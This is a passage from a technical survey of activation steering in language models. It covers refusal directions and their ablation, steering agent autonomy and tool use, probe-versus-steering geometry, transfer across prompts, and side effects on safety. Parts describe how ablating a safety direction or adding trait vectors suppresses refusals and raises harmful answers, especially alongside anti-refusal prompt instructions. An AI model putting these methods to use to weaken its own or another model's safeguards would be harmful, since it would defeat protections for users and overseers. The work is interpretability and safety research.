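For intermediate layers, researchers mostly report ordinary cosines between vectors and then test the vectors' effects. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors for eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and in Llama and Qwen models of similar size. Seven concern safety, including refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. The other four are refusals of requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person ("Why did you hit me?").

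In Gemma, the cosines between these vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Vectors computed from different samples of the same kind had average cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain the differences.

At the strength used for the main comparison, adding any of the eleven vectors made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Differences between vectors are hard to see when Gemma refuses nearly everything, so the weaker strengths are more useful for comparing them. At a strength of 30, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82% across the vectors.

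Some vectors are more potent than others, but they seem to produce the same trade-off between correct refusals and refusals of harmless prompts. Adding the vector for being treated as a person at strength 60 made the model refuse 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 66% of harmless ones. Adding the vector for help with crimes at strength 30 gave 98% and 66%, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.41. However, the test could show only small differences in the trade-off, because every vector already produced at least 89% of the desired refusals at the weakest strength.

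The vectors differed most clearly in how they made the model refuse. Steered with the vector for incomplete requests, Gemma responded to a question about stealing from an old woman by saying it didn't understand. With the vector for being treated as a person, it said it was an AI and couldn't steal. A judge model sorted 25 steered responses per vector by the reason they gave. The table combines these results for Gemma with the cosines and two other measurements. The last column gives the percentage of prompts of each kind that Gemma still refused after the researchers ablated a single safety direction. Without ablation, it refused all of them.

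| Kind of refusal | Cosine with core safety vector | Harmless prompts refused, strength 30 | Most common reason given | Still refused after safety ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as a person | 0.23 | 38% | Inability (100%) | 45% |
| Incomplete request | 0.13 | 38% | Unclear request (76%) | 34% |
| No definite answer | 0.31 | 40% | Inability (92%) | 45% |
| Unsupported ability | 0.30 | 38% | Inability (100%) | 45% |
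| Mixed safety concerns | 0.66 | 56% | Safety (56%) | 15% |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 66% | Safety (88%) | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 65% | Safety (72%) | 0% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 60% | Safety (100%) | 0% |
| Professional advice | 0.51 | 82% | Safety (100%) | 6% |
| Harmless but dangerous-looking | 0.63 | 65% | Safety (60%) | 4% |
| Core safety | 1 | 59% | Safety (100%) | 11% |

All four measurements separate the first four rows from the other seven, so angles in Gemma's residual stream carry information about effects, even without a special inner product. But this is one comparison between two groups, and the pattern was less clear in Llama and Qwen. In both models, the vector for being treated as a person most often produced refusals on safety grounds. In Qwen, the vector for incomplete requests produced no refusal in 60% of cases.

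### Why addition and ablation disagree

The last column shows that 34–45% of the non-safety refusals remained after the safety direction was removed, so these refusals must also depend on something else. Removing the direction still eliminated more than half of them, which suggests that safety and non-safety refusals share a component. Llama and Qwen still refused 11–49% of the non-safety prompts after ablation, but the researchers had chosen those prompts because Gemma refused them, so the other two models may not have refused all of them before ablation.

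In another test, Joad and colleagues ablated each of the eleven vectors separately on a mixed set of prompts. In Gemma, ablating any single vector eliminated at most 14% of refusals, even though adding any of them could make the model refuse almost everything. Ablating a vector computed from all eleven kinds together eliminated most refusals. Ablating the core safety vector eliminated under 2%. That is hard to reconcile with the large effect of safety ablation in the table, unless the two tests used different vectors or procedures. Ablation results appear to depend on how researchers estimate and remove a direction.

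A shared direction would explain why addition is so much more forgiving. Let u be that direction, and let r be a refusal vector of length 1 with cosine c to it. Adding αr moves the activation by αc along u, so a larger α can make up for a small c. If an activation has a component m along u and no other component related to r, ablating r leaves

m(1 − c²)

along u. With c = 0.5, doubling the strength gives the same push along u as adding u itself, but ablation removes only a quarter of the component. To remove 81% of it, c would have to be 0.9. Whether removing a quarter changes the behaviour depends on how far the activation was above the threshold, as in the earlier toy model.

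Joad and colleagues looked for the shared component with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary entries they call latents. For each kind of refusal, they ranked the 16,384 latents at a layer by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At the middle layer of the three they examined, 893 latents were among the top 1,000 for all eleven kinds. The remaining ones were more specialised, such as latents for requests to transcribe audio or write harassing messages.

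The kinds probably share less than this overlap suggests. Most of them used the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes their rankings more alike. Also, if fewer than 1,000 latents are more active on refused prompts, latents with no difference in activity must fill the rest of each list, and a fixed rule for breaking ties would put the same ones in every list. The steering results are better evidence. Adding the average direction of ten top-ranked latents increased both wanted and unwanted refusals, as the original vectors did, while randomly chosen latents had much weaker and less regular effects.

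Joad and colleagues conclude that the refusal vectors are different mixtures of common and specialised features, and that adding any of them acts as the same one-dimensional control over refusal. Measuring only whether a model refuses can't distinguish these mixtures, just as it couldn't distinguish Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions.

### Five traits and one tendency to act

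Yap (2026) makes a similar claim about agents in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Yap tried to steer five traits of a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference to the user. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on the latents of a sparse autoencoder to distinguish prompts that called for more of the trait from prompts that called for less, then converted the probe's weights into a steering vector in the residual stream.

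The model worked on 50 tasks under each of 36 conditions, for 1,800 runs in total. It could search the web, run code, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. The autonomy vector at strength 2 reduced questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10 (Cohen's d = 1.01 for the increase). All five vectors raised the autonomy score and lowered the deference score. Because the cosines between the vectors were at most 0.086, Yap concluded that distinct vectors mainly shift behaviour along the same axis, from asking to acting.

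The cosines are weak evidence that the vectors have distinct effects, since the vectors come from layers 15, 21, 22 and 23. Yao and colleagues argue that comparing directions from different layers requires an explicit map between them, and Yap also says that these cosines are hard to interpret. Only the vectors for tool use and risk share a layer, and their cosine is −0.065. Even at a single layer, though, nearly perpendicular vectors can have the same effect later in the model, as Soligo and colleagues found with their adapter.

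The autonomy score is a larger problem because it counts a model that stops working as autonomous. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything and as deferential if it does, so one score rises exactly as the other falls. At strength 5, the autonomy vector left the model making no tool calls, which counts as perfect autonomy under this definition. The unsteered model mostly asks, so almost any disruption could reduce asking and look like a shift toward autonomy.

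Disruption plausibly explains the effects of two of the five vectors, persistence and risk. Both raised the autonomy score more than the autonomy vector did, with a Cohen's d of 1.29 compared with 0.94. The two vectors came from different layers but had almost identical effects on all five scores. Neither clearly increased the number of useful actions, and at the setting Yap lists for the risk vector, 70% of tasks had no tool calls, compared with 38% without steering.

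Disruption alone can't easily explain the effects of the other three vectors, which were for autonomy, tool use and deference. All three made the model take more actions, but the kinds of action differed. Under the autonomy vector, 48% of tool calls ran code, which the unsteered model never did. Under the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches, and the deference vector produced a more varied mix. The autonomy vector also had no detectable effect when Yap added it only while the model was writing, not while it read the prompt. So the vector doesn't work by garbling the text as the model writes it, although it could still disrupt how the model reads the task.

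Yap reports no runs with random vectors of the same size, which would show how much steering in an arbitrary direction reduces asking. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) includes such a control in a study of truthfulness in Qwen2-7B. On 617 questions, steering along a random direction changed accuracy by −0.8 percentage points, and steering perpendicular to the learned direction changed it by −0.3. Neither change was distinguishable from zero. A stricter control would use random vectors with the same covariance as the activations. Yap also used only positive strengths. Negative strengths would be an easy additional test, because disruption should reduce asking whichever way the vector points, while reversing a push towards acting should increase it.

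The results therefore support the claim that three vectors all move the model from asking to acting, though they lead it to act in different ways. They don't yet show that the five traits share one axis. Showing this would also require better measurements, as Yap acknowledges, because all five scores come from counts of tool calls and turns.

### Predicting a behaviour and causing it

Yap compares the tool-use and risk probes, which used the same layer and autoencoder. They predicted their traits almost equally well, with an R² (the share of variance a probe accounts for) of 0.792 and 0.795. Yet Yap reports that the tool-use vector increased useful actions, with a Cohen's d of 0.39, while the risk vector's best result was a d of 0.00. Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts the trait without helping to cause the behaviour.

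The contrast is uncertain. With 50 tasks per condition, the 95% interval around 0.39 runs from about 0 to 0.79. In Yap's comparison of all five vectors at strength 2, the risk vector had an effect of 0.26 on the same count, so 0.00 was not its best result. The tool-use vector's effect in that comparison was 0.62, but 50 tasks are too few to distinguish the two effects reliably.

A direction that predicts a concept well may not be as effective for steering, because the best detector also uses coordinates that help only by cancelling noise. Suppose activations with and without a concept differ by 1 on average in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The difference-in-means vector is (1, 0), but the best linear detector points along (1, −0.9), because subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate cancels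 most of the noise in the first. The groups are 1 standard deviation apart along the difference-in-means vector and 2.3 apart along the detector. But when a researcher adds the detector to an activation as a steering vector, 45% of its squared length goes into the second coordinate, whose average is the same with or without the concept.

Probes and steering vectors are both lists of d numbers, but they are different kinds of mathematical object. A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe turns an activation into a score. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, the displacement (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) needs weights (0.5, 1) to give the same scores. The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8, although both still work as before. Yao and colleagues accept comparing the two by cosine if researchers state which geometry they assume. Park and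 colleagues describe adding a probe's weights to an activation as a type mismatch.

Better evidence for the gap comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, who studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a whole family of directions,

w = (Σ + ρI)⁻¹v

where v is the difference-in-means vector, Σ is the covariance within the two groups, and I is the identity matrix. A small ρ gives a direction that allows for correlated noise, as in the example, and a very large ρ gives the direction of v. To keep a direction from winning merely because it disturbed the model more, they chose each strength so that it caused the same average KL change on unrelated sentences.

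In the main experiment, which covered both concepts in all three models, the best direction for detecting a concept was never the best for steering it. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference-in-means vector. This pattern held in 59 of 60 cases when the comparison was repeated at ten depths, but the exact best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference-in-means vector, but using matching texts for probing and steering removed much or all of this advantage.

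*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions with a large influence on later layers. Their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but they steered much better than ordinary probes and often about as well as difference-in-means vectors. Ordinary probes therefore gain a little accuracy from directions that contribute almost nothing to steering. Two probes at a large angle may differ mainly in those directions, so the angle between them is a particularly poor guide to whether their effects differ.

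### How to decide whether two directions are distinct

The angle between two steering vectors is a useful first comparison if both come from the same layer and method, and if repeated estimates of each vector agree much more closely than the two vectors do. The refusal vectors in Gemma meet these conditions. But the angle can't establish that the vectors affect behaviour differently, because the part in which they differ may not affect the model's output.

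For someone who wants to control a model, two directions should count as distinct if adding them changes different things when their overall effects are equally large. By this standard, the eleven refusal vectors give one known way to control whether Gemma refuses, and at least two ways to control the reasons it gives. Yap's autonomy and tool-use vectors probably differ too, since one mainly leads to code and the other to web searches, but Yap didn't match the size of their effects.

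Ablation is the better test of claims about the model's own mechanisms. If removing direction r eliminates behaviour A but leaves behaviour B intact, and removing direction s does the reverse, the two behaviours depend on different things. Joad and colleagues' main ablation test shows only half of this pattern, because it removes a safety direction and compares what remains. Representational independence is a weaker condition, because it doesn't rule out that both behaviours depend on a shared decision.

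One experiment could apply both standards. Researchers would scale two vectors from the same layer so that both cause the same KL change on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, while keeping them weak enough that few scores reach their limits. They would then score many outcomes for each vector, such as how often the model refuses, the reasons it gives and which tools it uses. The vectors would count as having different effects only if their scores differed more than those of two estimates of the same vector from different prompts. Testing random vectors drawn from the activations' covariance would show how much of each effect comes from disturbance alone.

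Next, the researchers would remove from each vector its component along the average of the two, then add the remainder to the residual stream. If a shared component controls refusal, the remainders should change the reasons given but not the refusal rate. If the remainders still raise the rate at moderate strengths, the vectors must contain separate components that cause refusals. Finally, the researchers would ablate each original vector in turn and test both behaviours each time, to see whether the unsteered model depends on the vectors separately.

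## Whether one vector works across prompts and tasks

Researchers compute a steering vector from one set of prompts and usually want to use it on others. If a behaviour has a single direction, the vector should work on all of them. Failures are therefore evidence against a single direction, but averaging results over many prompts can hide them.

### Effects on individual prompts

The usual measure on multiple-choice questions is m, the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The effect of steering on a prompt is m with steering minus m without it. Suppose one vector raises m by 1.4 on each of ten prompts, while another raises it by 3 on six prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other four. Both have an average effect of 1.4, but the second makes the behaviour less likely on four of the ten prompts.

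Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report this variation prompt by prompt. They computed difference-in-means vectors for 40 datasets, mostly about personality and attitudes, in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. They measured m at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and took the slope of m against strength, which they call steerability. In several datasets, almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable, meaning that their slope was negative.

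Part of the variation came from the answer format. In many datasets the answers were "Yes" and "No", and vectors often worked better when "Yes" was the answer that showed the behaviour. Suppose a vector raises m by 0.5 through its effect on the behaviour but also shifts m by 1.5 towards "Yes". Then m rises by 2 when "Yes" shows the behaviour and falls by 1 when "No" does. If the two cases are equally common, the average effect is 0.5, but m falls on half of the prompts.

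Tan and colleagues balanced "Yes" and "No" answers when they computed the vectors, which cancels any constant difference between the two answers' activations, so the preference must have another source. For example, the behaviour's own direction might also make "Yes" more likely. The answer format accounted for much of the variance in some datasets and little in others.

### New wording and other models

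To test transfer, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the system message or before the user's question. They compared a vector computed on prompts of type A with one computed on type B:

relative steerability = (slope on B with the vector from A) / (slope on B with the vector from B)

A value of 1 means that the vector from A works as well on B as B's own vector.

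Datasets that steered well with the original prompts mostly steered well with the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. On average, though, the effects shrank, especially in Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't measure this, because it would be 1 even if every effect had halved. Transfer was also somewhat worse between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved differently. This is a practical problem, since people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

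Steering tended to work well on the same datasets in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. They computed separate vectors for each model, so this result doesn't show whether a vector from one model works in the other. That kind of transfer requires compatible activation spaces, as in the fine-tuned models that shared a misalignment direction.

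### Agreement and separation

Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines the activations used to compute steering vectors to find out why steering sometimes has the opposite of its intended effect. The experiments used Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets, with 250 pairs of prompts to compute each vector and 500 prompts for each test. Steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the test prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

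The first predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine between v and the difference within each pair. It depends on which prompts a researcher pairs, even when v stays the same. In the worked example from the first section, one pairing gives differences of (2, 1, 3) and (2, 1, 1), whose average cosine with v = (2, 1, 2) is 0.97. Swapping the partners gives (2, 3, 3) and (2, −1, 1), which lowers the average to 0.80.

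The second predictor, separation, is Cohen's d between the two groups' activations along v̂. Datasets with higher agreement or separation had larger average effects and fewer reversals.

The link with effect size comes partly from how v is calculated. When the differences disagree, they cancel in the average and leave a shorter v, so the same multiplier gives a weaker push. The individual differences were about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. For small pushes, the length of v doesn't change whether an effect is positive or negative, so the link with reversals is better evidence.

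If all the differences have the same length L, their average cosine with v is ‖v‖/L. This average cosine was therefore roughly 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. Even in the most steerable datasets, the difference for a typical pair is about 60° away from v.

A third predictor is what Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two groups. It correlates with steerability at 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. The correlation was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

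Directional agreement predicted steerability nearly as well, and a short calculation explains why. If the two activations in a pair vary independently, the average squared length of their difference is ‖v‖² plus that total variance. Agreement is then approximately

√(SNR / (1 + SNR))

The two predictors therefore measure nearly the same thing. An agreement of 0.5 corresponds to an SNR of 1/3, and 0.25 to 1/15.

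The intrinsic dimension of the differences predicted steerability poorly. The correlation was between 0.16 and 0.39, depending on the model, and was negative for the persona datasets. One vector may therefore still work when the differences spread over many dimensions.

### Why more prompts may not help

Low agreement could just mean that the vector is noisy. If the agreement is c, a vector from n pairs should have a cosine with the vector from unlimited data of about

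1 / √(1 + (1/c² − 1)/n)

For c = 0.25 and n = 150, the cosine is 0.95. Similarly, in Braun's thesis, vectors from 150 pairs had cosines above 0.95 with a vector from 500 pairs for most datasets. Too few pairs therefore can't be the main reason a third of the prompts moved the wrong way.

A steering vector can be wrong even when repeated estimates of it agree. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from seven types of prompt, and the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Repeated estimates from one type, using a few hundred pairs, had cosines above 0.99, so sampling noise probably does not explain the differences between types. Each vector could still combine a shared direction with something specific to its format. For example, the activation is recorded at the answer in some formats and just before it in others.

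High agreement between the activation differences can also be misleading. Putting the same instruction before every prompt that shows the behaviour makes these differences more alike. With such prompts and no answer filled in, ten pairs were enough on most datasets to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the vector from the full dataset. But these vectors steered no better than those from other prompt formats. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing datasets that share a format, but not for choosing a format.

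Datasets that steered poorly with one type of prompt usually steered poorly with the others. Braun's thesis concludes that adding a fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours. But on individual prompts, the different vectors' effects were only loosely correlated, and some correlations were negative. A different vector may work on a prompt that the first one steers the wrong way, so one vector's failure doesn't show that every fixed vector would fail.

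### Mentioning a hint

Nguyen and colleagues, who steered three models to mention hints in their written reasoning, also measured transfer. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, and one was the opinion of a Stanford professor. A response is converted if it mentions the hint only with steering, and regressed if it does so only without. The net effect is

(converted − regressed) / all responses

In Gemma 3 12B, the vector for the professor's opinion was tested on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where it converted 29% of responses and regressed 3%. On GPQA, a harder science test, it converted 22% and regressed 16%, a net effect of 6 points. Counting only conversions would make the vector look almost as good on GPQA as on MMLU. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, most net effects were close to zero.

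When a vector came from a different hint or dataset, its effect depended mainly on the hint or dataset it was applied to. The effect's correlation with that of the target's own vector was 0.87 across hints and 0.97 across datasets. Its correlation with the vector's effect in its original setting was only 0.11 and 0.22. The first two correlations are too high because both effects came from the same test questions. Using separate halves of the questions lowered them to 0.41 and 0.75, though the smaller samples also added noise.

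Nguyen and colleagues reported a shared direction only in Gemma 3 12B, the model that steering affected. Three of its four hint vectors aligned, while the smaller models showed no consistent pattern. But the vectors came from different layers, such as layers 3, 15, 32 and 33 in Gemma 3 4B. When the researchers built vectors from template responses at one middle layer, the average cosine between hints was 0.88 in both Gemma models and 0.71 in Qwen. The templates' common wording may have raised these figures, but the results undermine the claim that the smaller models lack a shared direction.

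Steering may have failed in the smaller models because of the choice of layer. The researchers chose each layer using linear probes, which fitted their training data perfectly but whose accuracy on new data didn't predict how well steering worked. They didn't report steering at the middle layer where the vectors aligned.

Vectors with similar effects also didn't have to point in similar directions. On GPQA, two kinds of vector trained by gradient descent were nearly orthogonal to the averaged vectors at the same layer (cosines within 0.04 of zero), yet had comparable effects. On MMLU, where Gemma 3 12B responded most strongly, all four methods of building a vector produced a net effect of 24 to 28 points.

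### Deciding to use a tool

In the second task, steering works even though the activations don't line up as we would expect from a single direction. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) had five models start each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". They steered only at these headings, using a vector equal to the average activation at reasoning headings minus the average at headings for a tool. Adding this vector should discourage the use of that tool.

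Adding the vector reduced tool calls in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, and ablating it increased them in all 15. Llama 3.1 8B normally made 1.93 calls per maths problem, compared with 0.35 when the vector was added and 2.25 when it was ablated.

If the vector captured a consistent direction, activations at tool headings should all have a negative component along it. Most did, but the components varied widely and often formed two clusters, one on each side of zero. Ablation also produced extra tool calls, which is puzzling because setting a negative component to zero should discourage the tool. The extra calls must therefore come from headings with a positive component, from indirect effects in later steps, or from general disturbance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cosines don't explain this result.

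One suggested explanation for the irregular geometry is that models learn about the tools from the prompt, whereas they learn concepts such as sentiment in training. The two clusters could also be two kinds of tool step, each with its own direction.

The vectors for running code, searching and asking the user seem to share a substantial component. Their pairwise cosines were 0.32 to 0.64. For each pair, Chen and colleagues also took the largest tenth of the coordinates in each vector and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.11 to 0.23, while two random sets would give about 0.05. They still regard the tools as largely distinct, partly because so few of the largest coordinates coincide.

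Transfer between formats was uneven. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector from the headings format removed 63.9% of tool calls when the model wrote its actions in JSON, a structured data format. A vector from JSON removed only 15.5% of calls when the model used headings. The JSON vector also caused malformed answers in JSON, so it may have been a bad estimate.

Results from Llama 3.1 70B also show that the best direction for detection may not be the best for steering. A linear probe distinguished code headings from reasoning headings perfectly on new data, but steering along its direction left 1.24 tool calls per maths problem, compared with 0.24 for the difference-in-means vector.

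### Choosing the output language

How reliably steering changes the output language depends on the languages involved and on which one the researcher steers toward. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested seven models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each layer, he ran a principal component analysis on sentences in two languages and steered along the component that best distinguished them. A response counted as a success if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for the target language and wasn't too repetitive. The table gives the percentage of responses that succeeded across all the layers and steering strengths tested.

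| Model | Other language | From English | To English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Chinese | 28.8 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Chinese | 14.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Chinese | 6.6 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 13.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Chinese | 20.9 | 34.5 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | Chinese | 11.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Spanish | 23.2 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Spanish | 20.2 | 35.9 |

Steering towards English was easier in every row. Part of the gap for Chinese may come from the scoring, which measured only the share of Chinese characters, so garbled text in the Latin alphabet could count as English. The gap remained for Spanish, which Srivastav scored with a language classifier. Steering between Chinese and Spanish was not consistently easier in either direction.

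A single axis can explain this asymmetry. Suppose English responses have a component of −3 along the axis, Chinese responses have a component of 1, and the model switches language at 0. Then a push of just over 1 switches a Chinese response to English, but switching an English response to Chinese takes a push of more than 3. An ablation result also suggests that English is the default. When Srivastav removed the axis at the last layer of Qwen 3.5 2B, the share of Chinese characters in responses to Chinese prompts fell from 89% to 18%.

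The best layers varied with the target language, even within one model. In Qwen 3.5 2B, layers 17 to 23 worked best for switching from English to Chinese. For English to Spanish, layers 5 to 7 also worked well. A researcher who tested only layer 6 might wrongly conclude that Chinese has no usable direction.

The success rate also depended on how the vector was computed. At equal perturbation size in Qwen 3.5 2B, steering towards Chinese succeeded 24.5% of the time with the principal component and 11.2% with a difference-in-means vector. Towards English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%. Srivastav computed a separate axis for each pair of languages, so these results show that the method carries over to new languages, but not that a single vector does.

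### Telling the explanations apart

A vector may fail to transfer because it is a bad estimate of one direction, because the behaviour has several directions, or because the behaviour's representation is curved. The first two are easy to confuse. Suppose the activations differ by (4, 0) in half of the contrastive pairs and by (−1, 1) in the other half, and on each prompt the behaviour increases along that prompt's own difference. The average difference is v = (1.5, 0.5), which has an inner product of 6 with (4, 0) and −1 with (−1, 1). Adding v therefore reduces the behaviour on half of the prompts, however many pairs we average.

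The vector (1, 2) works on both halves, with inner products of 4 and 1. If effects are linear and the groups' directions are linearly independent, a single vector works for all of them, though it may have to be long. So if an averaged vector reverses the effect in some groups, that doesn't show that control requires more than one dimension.

Separating the two groups of activations with a linear classifier doesn't show that steering will work either. Braun's thesis reports that classifiers separated them even in datasets where steering worked poorly. But the test used the same 1,000 activations as the training, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

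To check whether v is poorly estimated, researchers could compute it from two separate halves of the data and try several layers. If the halves agree, they could train one vector by gradient descent to raise m on every training prompt, then test it on new prompts. If the trained vector causes far fewer reversals than the averaged one, the average was the problem. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, trained vectors did no better than averaged ones, but both kinds used the same questionable layers.

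If the trained vector also fails, the gradient of m with respect to the activation gives the best local direction for each prompt. If there are several directions, the gradients should form groups, and a vector for one group should work on new prompts from that group but not on the others. If the activations lie on a curve, the gradients should turn gradually along it, so a vector should work on nearby activations and become less effective with distance.

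Tan and colleagues point out that continuous functions look linear over a small enough region, so success close to the original prompts is weak evidence for one global direction. Varying the steering strength can help explain a reversal. If the reversal persists however short the push is, v points the wrong way for that prompt. If a shorter push removes it, v was right at the starting point and the full push went too far. Researchers could then cover the same distance in short steps, recomputing the direction after each one. If that removes the reversal, the prompt needs a curved path.

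## How steering one behaviour changes others

A vector that works on every prompt may still change behaviours the researcher wanted to leave unchanged. Researchers call this interference or entanglement. If many behaviours share a few control directions, steering one behaviour should change the others too. But a vector can also have side effects because the prompts used to compute it differed in more than the intended behaviour.

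### Overlap and later interaction

Let r̂ be a vector of length 1 along which a second behaviour increases. Adding αv changes the activation's component along r̂ by

α(v · r̂)

Suppose a formality vector is v = (3, 1, 2) and warmth increases along r̂ = (0.6, −0.8, 0). Then v · r̂ = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so adding 2v also moves the activation by 2 along the warmth direction. Subtracting the overlap gives

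v − (v · r̂)r̂ = (2.4, 1.8, 2)

which is perpendicular to r̂. Even a small overlap can matter if the push is long.

Side effects can also arise in later layers. Suppose the second behaviour depends on the second coordinate of an activation (1, 1), and a researcher adds (3, 0) to get (4, 1). The added vector's dot product with the second behaviour's direction, (0, 1), is 0. But if a later layer takes the amount by which the first coordinate exceeds 2 and adds it to the second, (4, 1) becomes (4, 3) and the second behaviour increases. Adding (1, 0) instead gives (2, 1), which that layer leaves unchanged, so neither the dot product nor a test at low strength would reveal the side effect.

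When steering is weak, the dot product of the steering vector v with the gradient of the second behaviour's score would capture both overlap and interaction in later layers, because the gradient depends on those layers. Researchers usually compare v with a difference-in-means vector instead, which may point in a different direction from the gradient.

### Side effects across 18 datasets

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to reduce refusal, two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and inventing facts) and two kinds of bias (stereotyping and agreeing with toxic statements). They then measured side effects on the models' other behaviour, including sycophancy, favouritism towards brands, attempts to prolong a conversation, reasoning, moral judgement and political views.

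The study compared five methods. Two ablate a difference-in-means direction; one sets the component along that direction to zero, and the other sets it to its average on examples without the behaviour. A third adds a difference-in-means vector at the tokens after the user's instruction. The last two add principal components, one at a single layer and the other cumulatively across several layers.

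If y is a score between 0 and 1 before steering and y′ is the score afterwards, then

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y)/(1 − y) over the target's datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets)

Raising the target's score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so the effectiveness is 0.5. If four other scores each change by 0.02, the entanglement is 0.02. If one changes by 0.08 and the other three stay the same, the entanglement is 0.04, because squaring gives large changes more weight. Improvements count as much as declines, and random variation in the scores also raises the entanglement.

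Social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and normative judgement (moral and political questions) changed most. Their entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other models, while for reasoning it stayed below 2%. The test format may explain part of this difference. The main reasoning tests took a single token as the answer, whereas the social ones scored a longer response, in which a disturbance has more chances to appear. But the moral and political questions were also multiple-choice, so format can't explain all of the difference.

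Side effects often differed between models. Suppressing refusal severely worsened moral judgement in Llama but hardly affected it in Qwen. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. The political result for Llama is doubtful. Siu and colleagues note that this model often gives neither of the permitted answers to the political questions, so a change in phrasing can look like a political shift.

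Adding a principal component and adding a difference-in-means vector both improved Llama's factual accuracy by roughly 50% over its baseline. But the principal component also made Llama contradict supplied texts less often, while the difference-in-means vector made it do so more often. If this side effect came from a fixed link between factual errors and contradictions of supplied texts, it should have been the same for both vectors. However, the methods also add their vectors at different tokens, so the direction may not be the only cause.

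Some of the entanglement came from steering too strongly. By default, the researchers rejected any layer and strength that changed predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering, which intervenes only when a prompt's activations resemble a reference vector, reduced entanglement but did not eliminate it. In Llama, conditional steering against contradictions still made the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

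Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause of the interference, but say that their experiments don't test it.

### Ordinary traits and refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured how steering for traits such as openness and self-awareness changed how often models answered harmful requests. They used difference-in-means vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, the rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The largest changes occurred when the prompt contained instructions meant to prevent a refusal, such as a ban on apologies. Without such instructions, the change was usually below 15 points. The meaning of a trait did not reliably predict whether its vector would make a model more or less safe.

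A vector's cosine with the model's refusal direction predicted its effect on safety much better. In the test setting with the clearest effect, it accounted for 85–91% of the variance in safety effects in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest. The exact percentages are uncertain because the published significance levels imply only about nine or ten vectors per model. The cosine also seemed to matter for harmless requests. In the Qwen models, vectors aligned with the refusal direction caused more mistaken refusals, and vectors pointing against it caused fewer.

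Li and colleagues then subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction before steering. In the five larger models, the average change in the rate of harmful answers shrank by only about 15–25%.

A steering vector's overlap with a known direction can predict a side effect almost perfectly while causing little of it. Suppose every steering vector has a component a along the known refusal direction and 4a along another direction that affects refusal just as strongly per unit. The total effect is proportional to 5a, so a predicts it exactly. But removing the component along the known direction leaves four fifths of the effect. Li and colleagues give two possible explanations for the remaining effect. Refusal may depend on further directions, as in the cones of Wollschläger and colleagues, or later layers may rebuild the refusal component after researchers remove it.

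### Separating the safety cost from the trait

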